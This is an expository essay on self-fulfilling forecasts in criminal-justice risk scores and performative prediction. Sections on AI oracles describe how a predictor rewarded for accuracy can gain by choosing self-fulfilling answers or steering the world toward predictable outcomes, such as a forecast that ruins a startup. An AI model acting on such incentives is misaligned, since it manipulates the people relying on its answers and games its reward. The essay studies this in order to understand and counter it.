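# Self-Fulfilling Risk Scores and the Design of AI Oracles

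## How a forecast can change the outcome it forecasts

A risk score is an estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely a person or place is to have a bad outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts, police forces and parole agencies use risk scores to decide whom to detain, whom to supervise and where to patrol. Those decisions then affect the outcomes the scores were meant to predict. AI safety researchers worry about a similar feedback loop with oracles, which are AI systems restricted to answering questions. People ask an oracle a question in order to act on the answer, and their actions may change what happens.

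In an invented but ordinary case, police arrest a 23-year-old man for shoplifting. The county's pretrial tool adds up points for factors such as age, earlier arrests and missed court dates, and his total puts him in the highest risk category. After seeing this, the judge sets bail at an amount he cannot pay. He spends five weeks in jail, loses his job in the second week and his room soon after, and pleads guilty to get out. Eight months later, police arrest him again, for theft. An analyst checking the tool against the county's database finds a high score followed by a new arrest and counts the prediction as correct. At his next hearing, his score is higher because the formula adds points for the extra arrest and the conviction.

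Perhaps he would have stolen again anyway, and the database entry would look the same either way. But if the weeks in jail made the second arrest more likely, his score was a self-fulfilling forecast, meaning that announcing or using it made the predicted outcome more likely. A self-defeating forecast makes its outcome less likely. The same score would have been self-defeating if the judge had responded with text-message reminders and a bus pass, and these had led the defendant to attend every hearing.

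### Three routes from a score to the record

Using a risk score can alter recorded outcomes by changing behaviour, as when a man who lost his job while in jail steals after his release. It can also produce a detection effect, which is a rise in recorded offences caused by closer watching rather than a change in behaviour. If two people smoke cannabis equally often but only one is given weekly drug tests because of a high score, that person will have more recorded violations. Finally, using a score can cause censoring, which happens when a decision prevents anyone from observing an outcome. For example, if a man is kept in jail, no one can observe whether he would have missed court.

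Acting on a risk score can make the score look accurate. If the treatment given to people with high scores changes their behaviour for the worse, it adds bad outcomes in the group where the tool predicted them. Closer monitoring can have the same effect without any extra offending, because it detects more of the offences that occur. Suppose a worthless tool sorts 200 people at random into equal high-risk and low-risk groups, and 20 people in each group go on to commit an offence. If officers watch the high-risk group closely enough to catch half of its offenders, but catch only a quarter of those in the low-risk group, the record shows ten offenders against five, and the high-risk group appears twice as likely to offend.

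Censoring mostly hides evidence that a score is wrong. If a judge jails sixty people with high scores, forty of whom would have come to court, the record won't show those forty false alarms. Censoring can also create false evidence against a score. If an analyst records every jailed person as "did not miss court," high scorers will seem to miss court less often than they would have if released, and the analyst may conclude that the tool overstates their risk.

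The sociologist Merton named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, and depositors ruin the bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Merton's definition is narrower than the one above because he required the belief to be false at the outset. He was interested in what happens afterwards, when the prophet cites the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along, which Merton wrote "perpetuates a reign of error".

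Merton applied the idea mainly to race in the United States. White unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of union jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to take work from employers facing a strike, and the unionists then cited this to support their claim. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton pointed to industries where strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared after unions admitted them. This is the right kind of evidence, but he gave no figures, and other things may have changed in those industries too.

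Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a test for whether a belief is self-fulfilling. Suppose a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and therefore teaches the pupil better, and the pupil does well. The belief was self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have produced a different result. Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflected the facts. He does not consider this mistake unreasonable, because beliefs often do reflect the facts: gifted pupils do well and insolvent banks fail. Ordinary observation cannot distinguish a belief that caused the result from one that reflected the facts. The forecast for the man in the example was self-fulfilling only if his later record would have been different had the formula put him, with the same history, in a lower category.

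Researchers cannot observe the same person's life both with and without a forecast, but they can compare groups. In the classroom experiment that Biggs describes, experimenters picked pupils at random, told the teacher that these pupils had unusual promise, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the year. A randomised trial of a risk score works the same way. Researchers choose at random the cases in which the judge sees the score, so any later difference between the two groups that is larger than chance would produce comes from the score's use. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below a score threshold that changes their treatment. It assumes that a person with eleven points differs little from a person with ten except in how officials then treat them.

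### Whether a public forecast can be correct

Economists had encountered the problem before Merton named it. In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service sold forecasts of the business cycle, and in 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, wrote a book arguing against such forecasting. Friedman (2014) recounts his argument in *Fortune Tellers*. Morgenstern thought an economy was too complex to show the regular patterns that forecasters hoped to find. His deeper objection was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursued by Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is doing the same, and the chain of guesses has no end.

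In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, because in the Greek myth the oracle's prophecy starts the events that fulfil it. For a time Popper thought this effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones, though he later found that expectations play a role in biology as well.

The formal reply came in 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon, working separately, studied election forecasts, where voters may rally to the predicted winner or to the underdog. They asked whether at least one forecast would still come true after everyone had heard it. The answer depends on the reaction function *R*, which gives the true probability *R*(*p*) of an outcome once the forecast *p* is announced. A forecast is still correct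 after people have heard it and acted on it if *R*(*p*) = *p*, and such a forecast is called a fixed point.

A forecast of clear roads, for example, draws drivers in. Suppose an app announces that the chance of a jam on a bridge is *p*, and drivers' reactions make the true chance *R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the app announces 0, the true chance is 0.8. If it announces 0.8 instead, drivers stay away and the chance drops to 0.32. If it announces 0.32, they return and the chance climbs to about 0.61. This is Morgenstern's chase, and Grunberg and Modigliani later explained in *Reflexive Prediction* that this endless regress had led people to think correct public forecasts were impossible. But if the app announces 0.5, the true chance is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the forecast is correct.

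When the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1, a simple drawing can prove that such a number exists, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) show in *Performative Prediction*. The drawing is a square with the announced forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. Forecast and result are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function is a line across the square that starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal's lower end, and finishes on the right edge, at or below the diagonal's upper end. If it can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch or cross the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, the forecast comes true. For forecasts made up of several numbers, the 1954 papers needed Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result from topology.

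The condition about not lifting the pencil is continuity, which means that a small change in the forecast must produce only a small change in the outcome. Many risk scores violate it by design, because officials attach a threshold to them. For example, a court might supervise every defendant whose forecast chance of missing court is 0.5 or more. If a defendant has a 0.6 chance of missing court without supervision and a 0.3 chance with it, no forecast can be correct, because any forecast below 0.5 makes the true chance 0.6 and any forecast of 0.5 or more makes it 0.3.

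Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around the gap by letting the forecaster randomise. In the court example, a tool could give two thirds of such defendants a forecast just below 0.5 and the rest a forecast of exactly 0.5. On average, half of them would then miss court, which matches the forecasts. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently from data, whatever the shape of the reaction function, so long as the outcomes are bounded. He also shows that forecasts can pass every such accuracy check and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The court example shows this to a small degree, since no defendant's actual chance of missing court is about 0.5. The data such forecasts generate would also give an observer no sign that the forecasts were influencing anything.

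The 1954 theorem refutes the claim that public forecasts must fail, but it is much less useful to anyone who has to issue one, because a correct forecast may exist without the forecaster ever finding it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that a forecaster can announce the correct number on purpose only by knowing the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) narrowed the result further with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, in which a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

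### When several answers would come true

The proof allows the line to cross the diagonal more than once. This can happen only if the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself, as in Merton's bank. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Where nearly everyone copies others, a forecast can come true if people fully believe it, even when nobody could have made a correct forecast in private.

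Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 0.9 attracts enough money and effort to make the chance 0.9, while an answer of 0.1 drives them away and makes it 0.1. An answer of 0.8 would also make itself true, though only precariously. Each answer is right once announced, and the founder's question gives no reason to prefer one, so the rule the oracle uses to pick determines what happens to her company. Heitzig regards this choice, rather than the influence itself, as the danger, because a capable system could bias it towards outcomes it favours.

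The simplest worry about oracles is that a predictor rewarded for accuracy gains by choosing an answer that makes itself true. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) describe a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction causes investors to lose confidence, the company fails, and the system is rewarded for a correct answer. They draw this as a causal graph with a path from the answer to the state of the world and then to the reward. Where such a path exists, a system that maximises the reward can have an incentive to influence the world.

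Suppose training penalises the oracle by the squared gap between its forecast and the startup's result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If forecasting *p* makes the startup's actual chance of success *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8, and 0.09 for either 0.1 or 0.9. Training therefore favours 0.1 and 0.9 equally over 0.8, although one leads to near-certain failure and the other to near-certain success. If the low forecast were 0.05 instead of 0.1, its penalty would fall to about 0.05, and training would favour the forecast that ruins the company, simply because failure would be easier to predict.

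This argument is about incentives and does not establish that a given system would act on them. Everitt and colleagues note that their graphs can overestimate how often an incentive is present, and that their analysis assumes perfect rationality, which is almost always unrealistic. They also discuss one remedy, the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a predictor can achieve low error: learning, which means fitting the world as it stands, and steering, which means pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict. A court's scoring tool adds up points without choosing among self-fulfilling answers. It would assign the same category even if every judge ignored it, so any effect it has on defendants is a by-product of how officials respond. A capable oracle might work out how its readers would react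 to each possible answer and take that into account when answering. Studies of jails, patrols and parole offices can measure how strongly a forecast affects an outcome (the slope of the reaction function), but none of the predictors they observe chooses its forecast to exploit that effect.

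## What retraining on reshaped outcomes converges to

Agencies periodically refit their risk scores on recent cases to keep the scores current. If officials used the old score when deciding those cases, analysts fit the new score to outcomes that the old one helped produce. Retraining here means refitting a model on data gathered while its predecessor was in use.

Suppose that in a county without a risk tool, 20 per cent of defendants of a certain type are arrested again within a year. An analyst builds a tool that gives each of them a score of 0.2. Judges set harsher conditions when the score is higher, and harsher conditions make a new arrest more likely, so the true probability of a new arrest for a defendant with score *p* is *R*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Once judges see scores of 0.2, the arrest rate rises to 0.3. The analyst retrains the tool on the new data, and it gives a score of 0.3,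 which raises the rate to 0.35. The next two rounds of retraining give scores of 0.35 and 0.375, and the scores converge to 0.4.

At 0.4 retraining no longer changes the score, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The score is calibrated, meaning that the share of people with a given score who are later arrested matches that score. It is also twice the county's arrest rate before it bought the tool. The arithmetic would be the same if nobody's behaviour changed and officers made the extra arrests because they watched high scorers more closely.

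Now suppose judges respond to high scores with reminders and lifts to court, and *R*(*p*) = 0.2 − 0.5*p*. Retraining from 0.2 gives 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.125, and the scores continue to oscillate by smaller amounts as they converge to about 0.133. An analyst who checked both tools after they converged would find them perfectly calibrated, although one county's arrest rate has doubled and the other's has fallen by a third.

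### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the general theory and founded the field of that name. It describes a model by its adjustable numbers *θ*, such as the points a formula adds for each earlier arrest. Ordinary machine learning assumes the data stay the same whichever model people use. The paper instead uses a distribution map *D*, which assigns to each model *θ* the distribution *D*(*θ*) of people's features and outcomes that results from using it. A loss function gives the penalty for each wrong prediction, for example the squared gap between score and outcome.

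*L*(*θ*, *φ*) is the average loss of model *θ* on the data model *φ* produces. A model *φ* is performatively stable if *L*(*φ*, *φ*) ≤ *L*(*θ*, *φ*) for every *θ*, so that no other model fits *φ*'s data better. It is performatively optimal if *L*(*φ*, *φ*) ≤ *L*(*θ*, *θ*) for every *θ*, which compares each model on the data it would itself produce. Retraining leaves a model unchanged exactly when the model is performatively stable.

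An analyst can test for stability by fitting a new model to current data and checking whether it outperforms the current one. No such test exists for optimality, because current data generally do not show how a different model would perform once people acted on its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

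In the first county, the stable score of 0.4 has an average squared loss of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A score of 0 would have a loss of 0.2, because the arrest rate would fall back to 20 per cent and rarer arrests are easier to predict. The optimal score is therefore 0, although it is false. In the second county the optimal score is 0.225, which overstates the risk and so brings the true rate down to about 9 per cent. These false scores reduce arrests, but with other numbers the optimal score can increase them. If *R*(*p*) = 0.6 + 0.3*p*, the lowest loss comes from a score of 1, which predicts certain arrest and raises the rate from 60 to 90 per cent.

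Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a similar example with two groups. Suppose the outcome has a 60 per cent chance in one group and a 40 per cent chance in the other, and each chance shifts by a quarter of the difference between the group's score and 0.5. The stable scores are about 0.63 and 0.37. The optimal scores, which give the lowest loss, are 0.7 and 0.3, but the true rates would then be 65 and 35 per cent, so these scores exaggerate the difference between the groups. Retraining a court's points formula would not reach the lowest-loss scores, because each round only fits the data at hand. Training that rewarded a system for low loss after deployment would favour them.

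### When retraining settles

The central theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues shows that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. The three symbols are defined below.

- The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two data distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest amount of probability, multiplied by the distance it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. In the two county examples, changing the score by 0.1 changes the outcome for 5 people in 100, so *ε* is 0.5.
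- The strong convexity *γ* is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.
- The smoothness *β* is a maximum for how much the gradient of the loss (the rate at which the penalty changes as *θ* changes) can shift when the data or the model change by one unit.

The condition comes from comparing two models that differ by an amount *d*. The data they produce differ by at most *εd*, so the gradients of the loss on the two datasets differ by at most *βεd*. Moving one unit away from the best-fitting model changes the gradient by at least *γ*, so the models that best fit the two datasets are at most *βεd*/*γ* apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies any difference by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this number is below 1, the differences shrink towards zero and every starting point leads to the same stable model.

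For squared error, *γ* and *β* both equal 2, so retraining converges if *ε* is below 1. In the first county, the gap to 0.4 halves in each round, which matches the theorem's rate for *ε* = 0.5. The bridge forecast in the previous section, with *R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, also meets the condition. Each new forecast is 60 per cent as far from the correct answer as the previous one, so the forecasts converge to 0.5, although Morgenstern thought they would never settle.

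If people react more strongly, retraining can fail even though a correct forecast exists. When *R*(*p*) = 0.8 − *p*, the forecast 0.4 is correct, but retraining from 0.2 alternates between 0.6 and 0.2 forever. Retraining can also fail when the loss has no curvature. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues construct an example in which the loss is a straight line in *θ*, and *θ* is confined between −1 and 1. The best fit is always at one end of the range, so retraining jumps between 1 and −1 however weakly the model influences the data.

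The loss can also limit how far apart stable and optimal models are. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that the distance is at most 2*L*<sub>z</sub>*ε*/*γ*, where *L*<sub>z</sub> is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. In the first county the bound is 0.5, half the probability scale, and the actual gap is 0.4. The bound is useful only when influence is much weaker than it is in that county.

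A better algorithm would not generally help an agency above the threshold find a stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just beyond the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding Nash equilibria in arbitrary games, a problem unlikely to have an efficient solution. This holds even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters; for a single score, an analyst could find the crossing point by trial and error.

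The basic theory also assumes that a model always produces the same data, whatever models came before it. Criminal records violate this assumption. If a high score leads to an extra arrest, the arrest stays on the person's record and adds points at later hearings, even after the county has replaced the tool. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work that extends the convergence results to settings with memory, but the extended results also require limits on how strongly the data respond to the model.

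### Cut-offs

Now suppose that officials intervene only when a score is 0.5 or more, and that the intervention raises the chance of a new arrest from 0.3 to 0.6. Then 30 per cent of people who score 0.3 are arrested again, as are 60 per cent of those who score 0.6, because only the second group receives the intervention. Both scores are self-consistent, and the analyst's first guess determines which one retraining reaches. A first guess of 0.45 leads to 0.3 and a first guess of 0.55 leads to 0.6, and further retraining changes neither. The analyst could not tell from the later data that the second tool began by overestimating the risk people would have without the intervention.

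If the intervention instead lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.3, there is no fixed point, as with the supervised defendants in the previous section. Scores of 0.6 lead the court to supervise people, and the rate falls to 0.3. Retrained on that lower rate, the tool gives scores of 0.3, so the court stops supervising, the rate goes back to 0.6, and the cycle repeats.

In both cases the reaction function jumps at 0.5. The upward jump leaves a fixed point on each side, while the downward jump crosses the diagonal without touching it, so there is no fixed point. Neither case satisfies the conditions of the retraining theorem, because moving the score from 0.4999 to 0.5 changes the outcome as much as a large move would, so no finite *ε* exists. An agency that took a stable score as evidence that the tool works well could mistake a harmful intervention for a helpful one, and vice versa, because a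 harmful intervention can leave the score stable while a helpful one keeps it changing.

Perdomo's randomised forecasts restore a kind of stability. Their calibration error over *n* cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, the usual rate for data that the forecasts do not influence, and they can stay calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. His result applies when forecasts change outcomes but not people's features, so it fits a single hearing better than a series of them, where an arrest that follows from one score becomes a feature in the next.

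*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes this restriction and allows any response, including jumps. One of its methods fits each new model to all the data gathered so far instead of only the latest round, then picks one of the resulting models at random for each prediction. For the court that supervises at 0.5, this gives much the same mixture as in the previous section, with supervision in about a third of the rounds and an arrest rate near 0.5. No single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data this mixture produces.

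Stability of this kind is a weak reason to use a forecast. Under the mixture, half the defendants are arrested again and chance decides who gets supervision, although supervising all of them would bring the rate down to 30 per cent. Perdomo gives a starker example, in which the true chance of the outcome is *p* + 0.01 when the forecast *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 when it is higher. A random mixture of forecasts around 0.5 is almost perfectly calibrated but has a squared loss of about 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of 0.01, because the outcome would almost never or almost always happen.

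Each round of retraining also changes how officials treat real people, so *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for stable mixtures that need as few rounds as possible.

All these methods need outcome data, so censoring is a problem for them. If a court jails everyone above the cut-off, the analyst can retrain only on the people it released. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed outcomes can undo the guarantee of convergence to a stable model. If the analyst can set upper and lower limits on the probability of the missing outcomes, the paper's remedy is to train against the worst case within those limits. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the true stable model, but the analyst has to get the limits from a source other than the censored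 data.

### What survives strong influence

The 2020 theorem covers weak influence, and the hardness results concern the worst case under stronger influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) identifies a large class of problems in which retraining gives a useful answer however strong the influence is. In these problems, the average outcome for cases with features *x* is *s*(*x*) + *b* × score, where the stable signal *s*(*x*) does not depend on the model and *b* measures the model's influence. The first county fits this pattern, with a signal of 0.2 and *b* = 0.5.

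Suppose an analyst scores two districts by expected arrests, with signals of 2 in the north and 1 in the south, and *b* = 1.5. The first tool scores the north 1 and the south 3, which is the wrong order. Plain retraining changes the scores to 3.5 and 5.5, then to 7.25 and 9.25. With further retraining, both scores grow without limit, and the south's score stays two points above the north's.

Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty *δ* × score² to the loss and so pulls scores towards zero. Each new score then equals (*s* + *b* × old score)/(1 + *δ*), and retraining converges whenever the size of *b* is less than 1 + *δ*. With *δ* = 3, the two districts' scores go from 1 and 3 to about 0.88 and 1.38, then to 0.83 and 0.77, and approach 0.8 and 0.4. The scores rank the districts correctly after two rounds, and the ratio between them is also correct in the limit. The final scores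 are too low, however, because with those scores police would record 3.2 and 1.6 arrests, four times what the tool predicts.

This is what Hardt means when he says that retraining finds the direction of the stable signal. It preserves the ranking but not the scale. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that regularising strongly enough to force convergence can destroy the meaningful stable points. The example partly supports this warning. The penalty does remove the stable point, but that point was meaningless, since it gave the north a score of −4 arrests, and the penalty produces a useful ranking in its place. An agency that needs a probability, for instance to compare with a legal standard, would still have to correct the scale.

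Hardt also shows how to make that correction without waiting for convergence. In his model, the strength of the influence, *b*, equals the ratio of each change in the score to the change before it. The first county's scores went from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.35, so the second change was half the first, and *b* = 0.5. Subtracting the influence gives the original rate of 0.2. An agency that kept its old models could try this calculation, but it would be reliable only if nothing else that affects arrests had changed in between.

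Applied to arrest data, several of the assumptions look doubtful:

- **What the signal contains.** The stable signal is whatever part of recorded arrests does not depend on the model. If police already patrolled the north twice as heavily before the tool arrived, and would go on doing so without it, that difference is part of the signal. Retraining would then converge to the old pattern of policing, even if people offend equally often in both districts.
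- **Equal influence.** The ranking result needs the same *b* everywhere. Suppose both districts have a signal of 1, but *b* is 1.5 in the north, where officers react strongly to scores, and 0.5 in the south. With *δ* = 3 the scores tend to 0.4 and about 0.29, and the tool ranks the north as riskier purely because of how officers react.
- **A smooth response.** The outcome has to change in proportion to the score. Hardt extends the result to probabilities whose log-odds change in this way, but a hard cut-off fits neither version.
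- **Continued observation.** Use of the model may make some kinds of case much rarer in the data, but none may disappear. A patrol map that stopped sending officers to some streets, or a court that jailed everyone in the top category, would violate this condition.

Convergence can also be slow. Hardt's example of strong influence is a website where the display ranking accounts for 90 per cent of a click and the quality of the item for 10 per cent. For rankings, he analyses a second method, which rescales the scores to a fixed overall size after each round. When influence is nine times as strong as the signal, as in this example, his bound on the remaining error shrinks by a tenth per round, so it takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial value. That would take an agency that refits its tool once a year about 22 years, though a website might retrain that often in a month.

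### Why accuracy after deployment can hide harm

Agencies and hospitals commonly validate a tool by checking its discrimination, or how well it separates people who have the outcome from those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless tool and 1 for a perfect one.

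van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm people while its AUC holds steady or rises. In their example a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for patients with good predictions, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now treats the patients who gain nothing and turns away those who would benefit.

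Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital used to treat everyone, and 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast ones survived six months. Without treatment, only 20 of the fast group survive, while the slow group does as well as before. Twenty more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. An evaluator who looked only at discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

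Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out exactly when this happens in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an unchanging mix of patients. The old policy treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only people whose score is above a threshold. As long as the change in treatment affects outcomes, an evaluator can tell whether the model helped or harmed from whether the AUC rises or falls, but only if they also know the old policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

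| Predicted outcome | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (such as a new arrest) | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Bad | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Good (such as survival) | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Good | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |

The first row most closely matches a court that begins to detain or supervise people with high scores. A rising AUC there would mean the new treatment had caused more arrests among the people who received it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this case less likely in medicine, where treatments usually reach patients only after trials have shown that they help on average. Detention has no comparable approval step. The same row also covers the opposite mistake, in which an agency scraps a helpful tool because preventing arrests lowered its AUC.

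These cases can occur without extreme numbers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated treatment effects in a range they consider reasonable and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment. High accuracy on historical data did not prevent this, because neither the conditions for harm nor those for a rising AUC depend on it. The table does not apply directly to most courts, because judges never treated all defendants alike and real tools use many features.

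They also show that a model calibrated on data from before its deployment becomes miscalibrated afterwards if it changes treatment in cases where treatment affects the outcome. In the first county, the original score of 0.2 was correct before judges saw it and wrong afterwards, when 30 per cent of defendants were arrested again. Retraining removed that error, which was evidence of the tool's effect. Once the score reaches 0.4, an auditor can find the problem in the accuracy figures only by testing the current tool on cases from before the county had one, where its scores would be twice the actual rate.

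Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from American and European medical regulators and found that it centred on monitoring predictive performance. They recommend tracking treatments and outcomes instead, and warn that anyone who simply compares outcomes before and after deployment may mistake other changes for the model's effect. In their view, the best evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigns which doctors can see the predictions. If the first county ran such a trial with its judges, it could expect about 40 per cent of defendants to be arrested again where the judge saw the score, and about 20 per cent where the judge did not.

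## Pretrial risk scores and jail detention

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, order detention, or set bail, a sum the defendant must put up to be released. Many courts now show the judge a risk score before this decision.

A pretrial risk score can be self-fulfilling only if it changes some judges' decisions, those decisions change what later happens to defendants, and those outcomes affect the defendants' next scores. These effects multiply, so if judges mostly ignore the score, the feedback loop is weak even if jail does a lot of harm.

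### Whether judges act on the score

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could override it. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the change. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to an issue brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), but it rose by 4. The median judge overrode the default about two thirds of the time.

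The 4-point rise measures the score's influence better than the override rate does, because a judge who follows the default in a third of cases may be doing so mostly for people the judge would have released anyway. The score can feed a loop only when it changes a decision, and in Kentucky the net change was about a ninth of what the recommendations called for.

The best evidence on timing comes from Travis County, Texas. The county had no general scoring policy until 14 January 2013, when it began scoring over three quarters of the people it booked into jail. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, used that date as a cut-off and compared people arrested just before it with people arrested just after. The county had not advertised the date, so the two groups should differ little. A pretrial officer interviewed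 each defendant, added up points for factors such as age, unemployment and missed court dates, and often recommended release or detention.

Release without money bail rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. The share of defendants held for more than two days fell by about 3 points, from roughly 35 per cent to 32 per cent. About a fifth of defendants still went unscored, so if the policy worked only through the scores, its effect on detention was nearer 4 points per person scored. Sloan and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if the policy had begun on each of 910 earlier dates. The rise in release was bigger at the real date than at 98 per cent of those dates, and the fall in detention was bigger than at 96 per cent of them.

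The increase in release lasted about two months. Sloan and colleagues can't confidently explain why it ended, because their design measures only what happened near the threshold. Judges and officers had training just before the launch, and they may have been attentive for a while before going back to old habits. Stevenson also found some evidence of fading in Kentucky, under a different policy and with a different method, so a quirk of Travis County is a less likely explanation.

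A broader review found a larger effect, but on weaker evidence. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) pooled 22 studies of 1.4 million adults and adolescents, covering decisions before trial, at sentencing and at release from custody. Adopting a tool was associated with 37% lower odds of detention and similar placements (odds ratio 0.63). The same reduction in odds in Travis County would have lowered detention from 35 in 100 to about 25, more than three times the fall that Sloan and colleagues found. The result was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers removed the studies with a high risk of bias.

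How the court presents a score also matters. The economist Albright studied Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, when judges kept receiving the same predictions but the recommendations attached to them changed. In *Who decides?*, an account of this work for the Minneapolis Fed, McKay (2025) reports that adding recommendations changed the judges' bail decisions. So part of judges' apparent response to a forecast is a response to the advice that comes with it. Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, write that advice themselves. In *How the PSA Works*, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research tells each locality to draw up a matrix matching scores to release conditions. Two counties could therefore give a defendant the same score and have quite different reaction functions.

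Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically, to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them. A score does not influence a judge who cites it only when it supports a decision already made. Interviews can't measure how often that happens, but they suggest one reason why a score can appear in every file and change few outcomes.

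All of these adoption studies measure an average, but a self-fulfilling forecast depends on how much likelier detention becomes when the same person gets a higher score. The Kentucky and Travis County totals don't measure this directly. A new tool may lead a judge to release one person with a low score and jail another with a high one, and the two changes cancel in the county's detention rate. Viljoen and colleagues did find the decreases mainly among low-risk people, which fits a tool whose chief effect is to get low scorers out of jail. Low scores can be self-fulfilling too. If jail makes later arrests more likely, a low score that keeps someone out of jail also lowers that person's chance of a later arrest.

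### What detention does to the people detained

Pretrial detention changes plea bargaining. A defendant at home can wait for the prosecutor's evidence to weaken. One who has already spent a month in jail may be able to leave the same day by pleading guilty in exchange for a sentence of time served, but has to stay in jail to fight the charge.

Sloan and colleagues cite five studies in which pretrial detention made conviction more likely, among them Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) and Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017). Dobbie, Goldin and Yang used the chance assignment of defendants to bail judges. A strict judge detains some people whom a lenient judge would have released, so comparing the two judges' defendants works much like a randomised trial. The same research links less detention with steadier employment, which is one way a jail stay could affect offending long after it ends.

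*The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022) is a much larger study with a weaker design. It covers 1,487,107 people booked into Kentucky jails between 2009 and 2018, and compares those held for different lengths of time, adjusting for factors such as charge, sex, race and time spent in the community. It finds no consistent relationship between detention and missed court dates. Longer stays were associated with more missed dates in some models and fewer in others.

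The results for rearrest before trial were more consistent. People held into a second day were 1.24 times as likely to be arrested again as those released within 24 hours, and people held into a fourth day were 1.45 times as likely. The ratio then stayed between about 1.4 and 1.6 up to the twentieth day.

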